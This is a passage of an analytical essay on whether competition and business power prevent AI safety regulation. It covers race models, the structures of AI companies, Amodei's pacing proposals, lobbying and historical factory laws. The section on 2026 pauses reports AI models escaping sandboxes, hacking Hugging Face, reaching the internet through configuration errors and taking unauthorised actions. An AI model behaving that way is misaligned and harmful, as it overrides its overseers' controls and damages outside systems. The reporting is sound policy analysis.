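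## Does competition stop companies from restraining themselves?

Pueyo counted on persuading powerful people, but even executives who already think AI development is moving too fast may lose their customers to competitors if they slow down alone.

### Two companies and a penalty

Suppose two companies are developing advanced AI. Each can be careful, which takes time and money, or rush. The numbers below stand for everything a company values, including its profits and its own safety.

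| | B takes care | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A takes care** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A rushes** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Two companies, A and B, each choose whether to take care or rush. If B takes care, A gets 3 points for taking care and 4 for rushing. If B rushes, A gets 1 for taking care and 2 for rushing. A therefore gains a point by rushing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both rush and get 2 each, although both would prefer to take care and get 3 each. This is the standard form of a collective-action problem, and it can lead even people who sincerely want to be careful to rush.

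Now suppose a government imposes a 2-point penalty on any company that rushes. Against a careful rival, rushing then brings 2 points and taking care brings 3. Against a rival that rushes, rushing brings 0 and taking care brings 1. Taking care is now the better choice whatever the rival does, so both companies take care, get 3 points each and avoid the penalty. They still compete on price and quality, as British mill owners did after the Factory Acts limited working hours for all of them.

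The rule depends on inspection. Any penalty above 1 point is enough if a company that rushes is certain to be caught, but a 2-point penalty works only if inspectors catch more than half of the companies that rush. The rule also has to cover both companies. If only A promises to take care, B rushes and A ends up with 1 point, the worst result in the table.

Real companies compete repeatedly, which gives voluntary restraint a better chance. Suppose two companies each release a model every year, and each promises to take care for as long as the other does. A company that breaks the promise gains 1 point this year and loses 1 point in every later year, because its rival starts rushing too. Keeping the promise is the better choice if the company values next year's points more than half as much as this year's. The arrangement fails if the companies cannot monitor each other, or if one of them believes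 that this year's model will decide the race.

### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, studied a race of that last kind. They worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and assumed that the first truly powerful AI would change everything, so only first place counts. Their model has five ingredients:

- **n** is the number of teams.
- **c** is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and µ. A large µ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners.
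- **s** is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- **c − s** is the team's score. The team with the highest score builds its AI first, and the AI works safely with probability s or causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- **e** is enmity, from 0 to 1. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. At an enmity of 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

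Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. The answer depends on what the teams know. In each case below, safety cannot go above 1:

- If nobody knows any team's capability, every team chooses s = µ/(e·n).
- If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses s = c/(e·(n − 1) + 1).
- If everybody knows everything, the leading team chooses s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead in capability over the second team.

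If two teams have an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2 and know nothing, the formula gives 2/(1 × 2) = 1, or complete safety. A team that cut its safety to 0.9 would raise its chance of winning from 50% to about 55%, but a tenth of its wins would be disasters. Its overall chance of success would fall to about 49%, so cutting safety would not help it, and the risk of disaster is zero.

If each team knows its own capability, it sets its safety at half that number, so weak teams take the largest risks. The more capable team still wins. The better of two random teams has an average capability of 4/3, so its average safety is 2/3 and the risk of disaster is one in three.

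If capabilities are public, the leader has to consider how far behind the second team is. Suppose their capabilities are 1.5 and 1.1. If the leader chose a safety of 0.7, its score would be 0.8, and the second team could win by setting its own safety just below 0.3. With an enmity of 1, the second team would prefer even that small chance of success to losing. To remove that incentive, the leader has to cut its safety to 0.4, the size of its lead. The risk of disaster in this race is then 60%. Averaged over all possible leads, the risk is 5/12, or about 42%.

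The same formulas show what happens with more teams or less enmity, still with a µ of 2:

| Risk of disaster | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, more teams and more enmity between them make the race more dangerous. They write in their abstract that danger also grows the more teams know about each other and themselves, but their results include exceptions. The race is always safest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own, but public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when skill and enmity both matter little. For example, with two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and a µ (the importance of skill) of 0.5, the risk is 78% if teams know only their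 own capability and 67% if they know everyone's.

Adding teams can also lower the risk. When teams know only their own capability, an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 6 give a risk of about 2.1% with two teams and 0.5% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is unlikely to be the best of five.

In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were in almost complete ignorance, since nobody knew how hard the problem was. Companies now publish test scores when they release models, so the situation is probably closer to the public case, in which rivals know each other's capabilities. This isn't an argument against safety audits, because an inspector can check a company's precautions without telling its rivals how capable its next model is.

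In all three cases the most capable team wins, just as it would if every team took full precautions, so the teams as a group gain nothing from the risk. A rule that required complete safety from every team would remove the danger without changing the winner, which is the same result as with two companies. But the rule would have to apply to all the teams, and some may be in other countries.

In this simple model, there is one race with one prize, no team can stop halfway, and people outside the teams do not count. Real companies release many AI models, learn from accidents, and deal with courts and customers. The percentages are therefore poor forecasts, but the link between a leader's safety and the size of its lead also appears in company policy.

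### Structures meant to limit the pursuit of profit

The founders of three leading AI companies foresaw some of this pressure and tried to protect their companies from it through legal structure.

DeepMind's founders sold the laboratory to Google in 2014 and then spent years trying to regain some independence. According to a 2021 Wall Street Journal report, they wanted a separate legal structure and considered one similar to a non-profit. They argued that no single company should control such powerful AI. Google ended the talks in 2021. Suleyman's remark to Heuer about established companies draws on this experience.

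Google has since gradually reduced DeepMind's autonomy in order to put its AI into more products and earn more from it, according to a Reuters report cited in *谷歌 AI 重组内幕曝光* (杨, 2026). In April 2026, while Anthropic was pressing ahead with a powerful new model, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin urged hundreds of staff to speed up. In August, Demis Hassabis handed the post of chief executive to his deputy, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had closer ties to Google's cloud business, and became chairman, with fewer management duties. That month Google also postponed its new flagship model by two months because the model still lagged behind competitors in programming.

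OpenAI started with the independence that DeepMind wanted. It began in 2015 as a non-profit, but computing power was expensive, so in 2019 it created a subsidiary that could take investors' money. The non-profit's board controlled the subsidiary, and a cap limited the first investors' returns to 100 times their investment. In November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. More than 700 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, and Altman was back within five days. The board had the legal right to remove him, but it could not run a company whose staff and main investor wanted him to stay.

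In October 2025 OpenAI turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, whose directors may weigh a public purpose against shareholders' returns, and removed the cap on profits. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held about 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%. The Foundation kept the right to appoint the company's directors, so OpenAI has not formally ended non-profit control, but ordinary investors now have much more at stake. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that a safety committee of the Foundation's board may oversee decisions about whether a model can move to its next stage. Such a committee could stop a dangerous release, but the events of 2023 give reason to doubt that it could resist both employees and investors for long.

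Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, is also a public benefit corporation. It added a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can choose some of its directors, and eventually a majority. The trust protects the board from pressure by investors but doesn't reduce the pressure from competitors.

In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. It revised that pledge in February 2026. According to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*, the new version commits the company to delaying dangerous models only while it believes it has "a significant lead". In the race model, when capabilities are public, the leader is exactly as careful as its lead allows. Anthropic's new condition nearly describes that equilibrium. It offers the least protection in a close race, when companies have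 the strongest reason to cut corners.

The change has a reasonable defence. If less careful companies are about to build the same thing, a pause by one company may not make anyone safer, and it makes a relatively careful developer fall behind. Voluntary policies can also be useful even if companies can break them, because legislators find it easier to require a practice that several companies already follow. Both arguments depend on somebody eventually turning the practice into a rule.

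### The pauses of 2026

Both Anthropic and OpenAI stopped work for the sake of safety more than once in the months after February, though nobody then had much reason to expect it of Anthropic.

The first trigger came in July, when OpenAI was testing models with their usual safeguards switched off inside a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep software off the internet. The models used a software vulnerability to get out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. The pause covered only some of its training, according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack*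 (2026). OpenAI said the pause was two weeks for the training that prepares models for release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

Anthropic disclosed its own pause about two weeks after OpenAI's announcement. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported that the company had stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks. Two incidents had come to light in late July, and in one of them its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) describes the effect on product work. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, and product teams stopped work on new features. Each team had to meet security targets before returning to its previous work. Axios also notes that neither company was stopping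 AI development altogether.

OpenAI paused training again on 20 September, after a research model exploited a configuration error and reached an outside chatbot from an environment that should have had no internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training restarted on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI used a great deal of computing power to have teams of AI agents attack its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software vulnerabilities, escaped from sandboxes and reached the live internet. According to Business Standard, they found weaknesses in almost every service that still had some outside connection. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and now trains its frontier models without internet access.

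OpenAI also withheld a finished product, GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to release the model in October, but in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do. On 18 November, OpenAI said it was still holding back the model, among others, and acknowledged that its new requirements slow releases. It did not say how much revenue it had lost.

All these decisions followed an escape, an unauthorised attack or a failed test. Such events give a company selfish reasons to act, since it could face lawsuits, lose customers or have its own systems damaged. In terms of the two-company example, the incidents reduced the reward for rushing. The decisions show that competition does not prevent every pause, but they are weak evidence that a company will sacrifice its own interests for everyone's safety. It is hard to say whether Anthropic followed OpenAI's example in August,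 because it had incidents of its own.

Anthropic's decision of 30 November is a better test. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and that no incident prompted it. Amodei called six weeks substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up about half of a three-month lead. The decision also went beyond the February policy, which calls for restraint only while Anthropic has a significant lead.

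Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, and Amodei described the delays as costly, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The company will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on later ones. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that dozens of technical staff had moved to safety and security work and that more than 100 others, including leaders of capabilities research, would join them. The company had also found and fixed over 18,000 internal security problems.

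Anthropic's share price rose by 15.9% on the day of the announcement. The company had first sold shares to the public on 19 November, raising $81 billion. One day's trading proves little, especially for a new share that had already fallen a long way from its peak, but the rise counts against the idea that shareholders always force companies to rush. Some shareholders may think a serious accident would cost more than a six-week delay.

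The delay was small compared with the increase in the speed of development. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, had estimated a few weeks earlier that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. A company that works twice as fast but loses six weeks in a year still makes almost 1.8 times as much progress as the year before.

Rivals showed little sign of following. In an interview reported the same day, Google DeepMind's Kavukcuoglu said that "being at the frontier is priority zero" (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). He was not replying to Anthropic, and he promised to keep people in charge as AI does more of the work of improving AI. But Google had released four new versions of Gemini in recent months, which had helped it catch up. Its parent company expected to spend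 about $205 billion in 2026, mostly on AI infrastructure. Amodei will find the next delay harder to justify if Google uses the six weeks to overtake Anthropic.

### Amodei's case for a slower pace

Amodei gave his reasons in two essays. In the first, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) argued that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He did not want to halt training or technical progress. Two things had changed his mind. The first was AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI, a process he thought could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over much of the internet.

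In 2023 he saw little point in a pause, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. Current models misbehave in ways worth studying, and he believes an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three parts. Companies would give independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Their governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access and asked governments to require the same of its rivals.

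Amodei concedes that some useful agreements between companies are "legally challenging" and need government support. Agreements between rivals to hold back a product are suspect under American competition law because they usually hurt customers. Two companies could therefore get into legal trouble for agreeing to take precautions that benefit both. A law requiring every company to take care would avoid this problem, as would a special exemption for safety agreements, so a fairly narrow change in the law would be enough.

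*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives a more optimistic account of competition than the race model. It describes a "Race to the Top", in which responsible practices spread because they help a company attract staff and customers. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them, and says that those companies soon become interested in the practice. OpenAI did match his commitment on evaluators. The effect seems plausible for practices that are visible and fairly cheap, but less so for a long delay, which costs far more than hosting an evaluator.

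The blogger thezvi argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company has more influence over the others if it leads, so Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence to set an example, which encourages the others to race too. Amodei acknowledges this tension but believes that Anthropic's record supports its strategy. He rejects a complete pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

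### Karpf's reply

Dave Karpf, who studies the writings of technology executives, answered the September essay within a week in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He accepts that Amodei is sincere and that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but he objects to letting the industry design its own rules. In his view, all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, which was already winning the race, and Anthropic can revise them whenever they get in its way. He adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public.

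Karpf's best argument is that evaluators working inside Anthropic would be unlikely to stay independent. Amodei compares them to the officials who work inside banks, but the government requires banks to accept those officials and can impose heavy fines. An evaluator at Anthropic would sit beside people with the same skills and much higher pay. Karpf says the company advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator earning $80,000 would sooner or later apply for one. If the company's backers paid evaluators as much as its staff, the evaluators would hardly be independent. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

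Later events partly support him. thezvi reports that the companies have let evaluators in but, to protect their intellectual property, have not given them the full access employees have. Anthropic sold its shares on schedule. According to Diario TI, it also presents its November measures as experiments, so it remains free to end them, much as it dropped its earlier pledge.

Karpf is less fair when he writes that Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself. In the September essay, Amodei had already asked governments to make evaluators compulsory. According to Diario TI's summary of the sequel, he now wants a law that would let regulators block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor, compared with Anthropic's self-imposed 14 days. The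 law would apply only to frontier companies, which weakens the suspicion that he wants to burden smaller competitors. He also says that self-regulation is not enough, because a single company that ignored the rules could endanger the public.

Anthropic's interest in these rules does not make them bad, either. In the two-company example, both companies are better off with the penalty, so a selfish company could honestly campaign for it. Self-interest matters more in the details, such as who pays the evaluators, where the danger thresholds lie and whether a company that obeys the law can still be sued. Amodei would keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Karpf would start with the powers the government already has, and cites a suggestion by Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, that the agency could enforce existing law much more aggressively.

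By the end of November, both men wanted public authorities to have the power to stop a company, but they disagreed about how far to trust the companies' advice on using that power. Anthropic was worth about $1.3 trillion by then, and legislators who wanted to slow it down would also have to consider the jobs, tax revenue and savings that depended on its growth.

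## Does business have too much hold over government for regulation to work?

A theory from the 1970s holds that governments must keep investors content because jobs and tax revenue depend on private investment. Political scientists call this structural dependence. The theory predicts that legislators will weigh jobs and tax revenue before voting on an AI law. If the dependence is strong enough, a government will leave a profitable technology alone even when most voters want to contain it and no company has lobbied.

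As long as private owners decide where to invest, a change in officials' beliefs about free markets would not remove this obstacle. Even a socialist cabinet would face it.

### Reforms that bring their own punishment

The political scientist Charles Lindblom set out the argument in "The Market as Prison" (1982). Farrelly (2007), in *Lindblom on The Market As Prison*, illustrates it by asking why no party would double the minimum wage overnight. Many voters might like the idea, but some employers would dismiss workers and some investors would take their money abroad. Unemployment would rise, and the party would probably lose more support than it had gained.

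Nobody has to plan this punishment. A government can order people to pay a tax, but in a market economy it cannot order them to build a factory or hire staff. It has to induce them, mostly with the prospect of profit, so a reform that makes investment less profitable tends to reduce investment even if no business makes a threat. Politicians know this and drop many reforms before anyone debates them. Farrelly reports Lindblom's conclusion that democracy has arisen only alongside markets, but that no market society can be fully democratic.

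The minimum wage example is extreme, though. Governments often raise the minimum wage by smaller amounts, and in Farrelly's summary the market represses change without completely stopping it. By this argument, a cheap safety rule should survive where an expensive one would not.

In *Politics and Markets* (1977), Lindblom had already described what he called the privileged position of business. Blokland's *Politics is no Match for Business* explains the book using the example of Tesla's car factory in Brandenburg, a German state known for unemployment and emigration. Tesla planned to employ 12,000 people there at first. Another state also wanted the factory, and Brandenburg's leaders courted Elon Musk and took on many tasks, including clearing forest and moving a railway station two kilometres. No trade union or environmental group could offer a government anything comparable to such a factory.

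The same case also shows a limit to that position. Tesla had planned to start production in July 2021, but at the beginning of 2022 it still had only provisional permits, because environmental tests and residents' appeals were continuing. Musk complained about the growing number of rules, but Tesla stayed, and the factory opened in March 2022, about eight months late. A company that has spent billions on a building cannot easily move it. The same is true of data centres, although a company can move its researchers and models much more easily.

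### Why officials protect business confidence

The sociologist Fred Block tried to explain why governments serve business even when no business people run them. His 1977 essay, republished in Jacobin with a 2020 epilogue as *The Ruling Class Does Not Rule*, distinguishes the owners of capital from the "state managers" who run the government. Owners understand their own interests but have no common plan for society. State managers want to stay in power, and for that they need a healthy economy. A slump reduces tax revenue, makes borrowing harder and turns the public against whoever is in office. Since private investors largely determine how active the economy is, they have an effective veto over policy without having to coordinate.

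The veto works through business confidence, the sum of investors' judgements about whether a country is stable, whether taxes will rise and whether officials will interfere. Block describes what happens when a left-wing government wins an election and tries to push through major reforms:

1. Speculators expect inflation and sell the country's currency.
2. Firms raise prices to protect their profits, and money leaves the country.
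3. The government responds with controls on prices, imports and foreign exchange.
4. The controls frighten firms, which invest less, so unemployment and shortages follow.
5. The government abandons its programme, loses office or falls to a military coup.

Block drew partly on Chile under Salvador Allende, whom the army overthrew in 1973. He accepts that conspiracies occur but thinks ordinary business decisions would be enough to paralyse the government without them. Chile is a poor test of this, since the United States was working to undermine Allende.

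Block also had to explain why governments nevertheless grew so much in the twentieth century. Workers demanded protection, and officials gained power by providing it, though they chose the forms that would least offend investors. The biggest expansions came during major wars, depressions and post-war reconstruction, when investors' disapproval mattered less. In 1933 President Roosevelt could take the United States off the gold standard because the economy was already weak and investors still considered the country safer than the alternatives. In the epilogue, Block hoped that the pandemic would create a similar opening for a Green New Deal.

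Block's list of exceptions is too short. The United States passed the Clean Air Act in 1970, during a mild recession and a war that did not require the kind of mobilisation he had in mind. His reasoning allows for such a law, because state managers also fear public anger. After an AI disaster, they might accept lower investment if they thought they were more likely to lose their jobs by doing nothing.

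### How much the economy depends on AI

In 2025 the American economy depended unusually heavily on AI investment. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who had advised President Obama, calculated that spending on information-processing equipment and software made up about 4% of US output in the first half of that year but accounted for 92% of its growth. Without that spending, output would have grown at an annual rate of 0.1%.

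The calculation overstates the importance of AI. It includes ordinary computers and software, and much of the equipment was imported, so part of the spending supported other countries' output. Furman also pointed out that without the boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower and other industries would have grown more, perhaps replacing about half of the lost growth.

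Even so, officials have a reason to worry about an AI slowdown. Suppose an economy produces 100 a year and its AI investment rises from 1 to 2. That increase adds one percentage point to growth. If AI investment stays at 2 the next year, it adds nothing to growth, although the industry is as large as before. Growth could therefore fall by a point even if no laboratory closes. But releasing new models more slowly need not have this effect if companies keep building data centres and use them for safety research or existing products.

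AI may also weaken one part of Block's mechanism. He assumed that more investment means more jobs, so officials who protect investment become more popular. If companies invest in AI mainly to replace workers, voters could blame officials for the investment. Governments would still want the tax revenue, but protecting the industry would lose them votes.

### The test by Przeworski and Wallerstein

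In *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital*, Przeworski and Wallerstein (1988) used a formal model to examine the claim that governments depend structurally on the owners of capital. They found that the claim was false in one sense and might be true in another. In the model, owners divide their profit between investment and consumption, and they care about how much they can consume over time. The government can use taxes and transfers to change how much owners and wage earners consume.

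The kind of tax matters, as a small invented example shows. An owner has a profit of 100 and can either take it out of the firm now or invest it and take out 110 next year. The government taxes only the money the owner takes out.

| Tax on money taken out | Owner gets by taking it out now | Owner gets by investing for a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 110 |
| 50% in both years | 50 | 55 |
| 80% in both years | 20 | 22 |
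| None now, 50% next year | 100 | 55 |

In the first three rows, waiting a year increases what the owner gets by 10%. The tax takes a large share of the owner's consumption, but the share is the same whenever the owner withdraws the money, so the owner has as much reason to invest as before. The government can pass the revenue on to wage earners. The first half of Przeworski and Wallerstein's result is that, once the right taxes and transfers are in place, almost any division of consumption between owners and workers is compatible with continued investment.

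In the last row, the government has announced the tax but not yet introduced it, so the owner does much better by taking out all 100 at once. Investment falls, although the same tax would do no harm once it was in force. Even a rumour of the tax can reduce investment. If the chance of a 50% tax next year is p, the owner can expect 110 − 55p from investing, which is less than 100 whenever p is above about 18%. A party that promised such a tax could therefore damage the economy before winning the election, and voters might reject the party for harm that the tax would not have caused in the long run.

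A government can shorten this dangerous period by applying a tax from the day it announces it, or by subsidising investment until the tax starts. Neither remedy is perfect, because elections and parliamentary debates give owners plenty of warning, and owners who have paid one new tax may expect another. The example also leaves out investment abroad, where the tax might be lower.

Przeworski and Wallerstein studied the distribution of income, and their result does not carry over directly to AI safety rules, because a safety rule usually affects the return on the investment itself. If an audit cost 4 in the example without tax, the owner would still invest and get 106. If a long delay cost 15, the owner would get only 95 and would take the money out. So investment in AI could continue under audits, while a ban on training larger models would deliberately prevent some of it.

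Advance notice could also have the opposite effect on AI. If a law applied only to models trained after next January, companies would have a reason to train as many as they could before then. Legislators could remove that incentive by applying the law to every model still in use, no matter when it was trained.

### Lobbying, expertise and changes of job

Block thought investors would keep their veto even without direct influence on officials, including lobbying, campaign contributions and the recruitment of business people into government. He called such influence the "icing on the cake". Others consider it much more important and worry about regulatory capture, in which an industry gains so much influence over its regulators that the rules serve the industry instead of the public.

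AI companies have become more active in Washington. OpenSecrets, a group that tracks money in American politics, counted 648 organisations that lobbied the federal government on AI in 2024, up from 458 the year before. Over the same period, OpenAI's spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 to $1.76 million, and Anthropic's from $280,000 to $720,000. These sums are small for companies that were raising billions, and small compared with the roughly $24 million Meta spent on lobbying across all issues in 2024. Such low spending could mean that lobbying matters little, or that officials are so ready to listen that companies don't have to spend much.

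Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy about how companies exert influence for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Agenda-setting, meaning influence over which questions policymakers discuss, came up in 15 interviews. Advocacy came up in 13, influence over academic research in 10 and the control of information in 9. Seven experts mentioned the high status of people in the industry, and seven mentioned the industry's influence on the media. The experts mainly feared that AI regulation would be absent, weak or too focused on certain goals. The interviews give a useful list of channels, but they record what a small group of experts believed and cannot show how often a company changed a rule or what the rule would have been otherwise.

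Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, found that senior European Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI in 2023, of which 84 were with companies and trade associations, 12 with civil society groups and one with academics. This count measures access rather than influence. Officials writing rules for an industry have good reasons to meet its companies, especially when only those companies know in detail how their systems work.

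That reliance on industry expertise may be the most serious problem. A regulator that depends on a company's own tests cannot easily tell whether a proposed safety measure is impossible or merely inconvenient. It could hire its own experts, as Suleyman suggests, but the companies can usually pay them more. People also move between government and industry. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US government's AI Safety Institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. Such moves can spread useful knowledge, but they raise the same doubt about independence that Karpf raised about evaluators.

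Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, became an adviser to the French AI developer Mistral and a shareholder in it. He then campaigned against strict European rules for general-purpose models. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy argued that developers of these models should follow codes of conduct instead of binding rules. The three governments also wanted successful AI companies of their own, so they might have taken this position without lobbying, even though it looks like capture. The EU's AI Act still imposed binding duties on these developers, so the companies and three of the Union's largest governments did not get everything they wanted.

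In *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI*, Vertesi, boyd and colleagues (2026) argue that dominant firms can secure their position by pressing governments to remove regulations, offer subsidies or impose costs that new competitors cannot afford. They also describe five "decoys", including safety and regulation, that draw critics' attention away from the power and money behind AI.

The warning about rules that burden only newcomers is sound, and people can check it by looking at whom a law covers. The broader argument is harder to test. If a lack of regulation shows that companies are powerful, and new regulation shows that they have distracted their critics, then no law could count as evidence against the argument. A better test would be whether a law lets someone outside the company stop a release.

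### Divided companies and requests for rules

Businesses often disagree with one another. In 2025 Anthropic supported tighter controls on exports of advanced chips to China, and Nvidia, which sells the chips, publicly attacked Anthropic's arguments. These disagreements help legislators, who can use one company's experts to check another's claims. But they do little to answer Lindblom and Block, because investment can fall without any agreement among investors.

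Some companies also ask for regulation, as Amodei did in his September essay. In May 2023, Sam Altman told a US Senate committee that an agency should license the most capable models. The following month, *Time* magazine reported that OpenAI had privately pressed European officials to keep its general-purpose systems out of the strictest category in the planned AI Act. These positions do not strictly conflict, since a company can want a licence for future systems and lighter duties for its present ones. But a company's public request for regulation is weak evidence of which rules it will accept.

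### Quiet and noisy politics

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper compared the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands to find out when business wins. In a hostile takeover, one company buys another against the wishes of the target's managers. This can lead to layoffs and break a compromise between workers and managers, yet the public rarely follows the rules that decide whether such a purchase is possible.

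As a result, parties and legislatures mostly left the subject alone, and organised managers made the rules. *Quiet Politics and Business Power* argues that managers succeeded more through skilled lobbying and legislators' deference than through campaign donations. According to *Quiet politics* (2011), a blog post about the book, the four countries ended up with different rules because their business environments differed. In each country, business leaders generally got the rules they preferred.

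Culpepper calls this quiet politics. Politics becomes noisy when many voters care about a subject for a long time, because parties can then win votes by acting on it. In his example, executive pay, managers know more than most voters do, but their expertise helps them less once politicians have a reason to defy them.

Mark A. Smith found a similar pattern when he studied the US Chamber of Commerce, one of the biggest spenders on lobbying. According to American Affairs, he examined well over 2,000 issues on which the Chamber had taken a position, and it tended to lose unless the public agreed with it. Companies tend to unite on subjects that voters also notice, which gives politicians a reason to resist them. The study could overstate the limits on business power, because businesses may help to form the public opinion that later supports them, and a study of issues that unite business can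 miss the small favours that individual companies obtain.

Ten years after his book, Culpepper concluded in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (2021) that the world of business had changed but that quiet politics was "alive and well". Noisy and quiet politics can both affect the same AI law. If a cyberattack by AI agents makes headlines, legislators may respond by requiring outside audits. Officials then have to decide how capable a model must be before the law covers it, which tests it has to pass and how much an auditor may see. Few voters will follow those decisions, even though the decisions largely determine whether the audits work. On Culpepper's account, when officials write these details, companies could recover much of what they lost in the public argument.

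### What each account predicts

The accounts lead to different expectations about AI law.

| Account | Prediction for AI | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Structural dependence | Governments adopt cheap rules but avoid those that would reduce investment, except in a slump or an emergency | A government imposes a costly limit during an investment boom, without an emergency |
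| Regulatory capture | Leading companies obtain weak rules, or rules that mainly burden smaller rivals | Strict duties survive the joint opposition of the leading companies |
| Quiet politics | Companies lose while voters are paying attention and win on technical details | Details stay strict after the public loses interest, or laws stay weak despite lasting public concern |
| Reform within the structure | Public pressure produces binding rules, and regulators enforce them | Years of strong public concern produce only voluntary promises |

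A law that only requires companies to publish their safety policies would fit every row, because it costs little and still lets politicians claim they have acted. A law that allows a regulator to block a profitable model would be much more informative, particularly if the regulator used the power while investment was booming. If governments act only after an accident, Block and Culpepper could both claim to have been right, since an accident can be an emergency and also draw public attention.

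The record of legislation also leaves out the reforms that nobody proposed, which are the ones Lindblom cared about most. Their absence is hard to interpret, because politicians may have feared losing investment or may have thought the reforms unwise. Comparing countries can help. If governments that depend heavily on AI investment consistently adopt weaker rules than similar governments that depend on it less, structural dependence is a plausible explanation. But the countries with the most AI investment are also the most worried about losing a race with a rival state, so the comparison would have to separate that worry from the fear of losing investment.

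## Have market economies contained dangerous products before?

The history of older industries can test the arguments for and against reform without forecasts about AI. It can also test Suleyman's rule that every foundational technology ends up everywhere, although he acknowledges some successes in containment. According to survival8 (2026), a blog that summarises the book, his argument for treaties cites the phase-out of CFCs, the refrigerant gases that damaged the ozone layer. The Raspberry Pi Official Magazine adds guns, cars and electrical wiring, which it says regulation has made safer, though slowly and imperfectly.

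The five cases below all come from market economies, and in each of them private companies made money from whatever was doing the harm.

### The Factory Acts

British textile mills depended on children. The economic historian Carolyn Tuttle calculates that under-13s made up roughly 10 to 20% of the workers in cotton, wool, flax and silk mills in 1833. Children were cheap to employ, and many owners said they could not compete without them. According to Economic Historian (2021), some parents also opposed a law limiting child labour, because they needed the wages and disliked the government interfering in their families.

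An Act of 1819 set a minimum age of nine and a maximum day of 12 hours in cotton mills, but it left enforcement to local magistrates, so in practice owners could ignore it. The 1833 Act extended to most other textile mills, limited children under 13 to nine hours a day, and created four inspectors who could enter any working mill. In 1844 Parliament cut the children's day to six and a half hours and made them attend school for three hours, though it also lowered the minimum age to eight. The Ten Hours Act of 1847 limited the hours of women and of young people aged 13 to 18. A mill could hardly run without them, so the Act should have shortened the men's day too. Owners avoided this by having women and young people work in relays, until Parliament closed the loophole in 1850.

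Textile workers in the north of England had campaigned for these limits since the early 1830s, and most of them could not vote. Their allies in Parliament were mainly Tories and evangelical Christians, including Michael Sadler, whose committee collected testimony in 1832 about beatings, injuries and exhaustion. Parliament passed the Ten Hours Act in 1847, a year after the free-trade movement won the repeal of the Corn Laws, which had taxed imported grain. Some landowners voted for the Act partly because they were angry with the manufacturers about the repeal.

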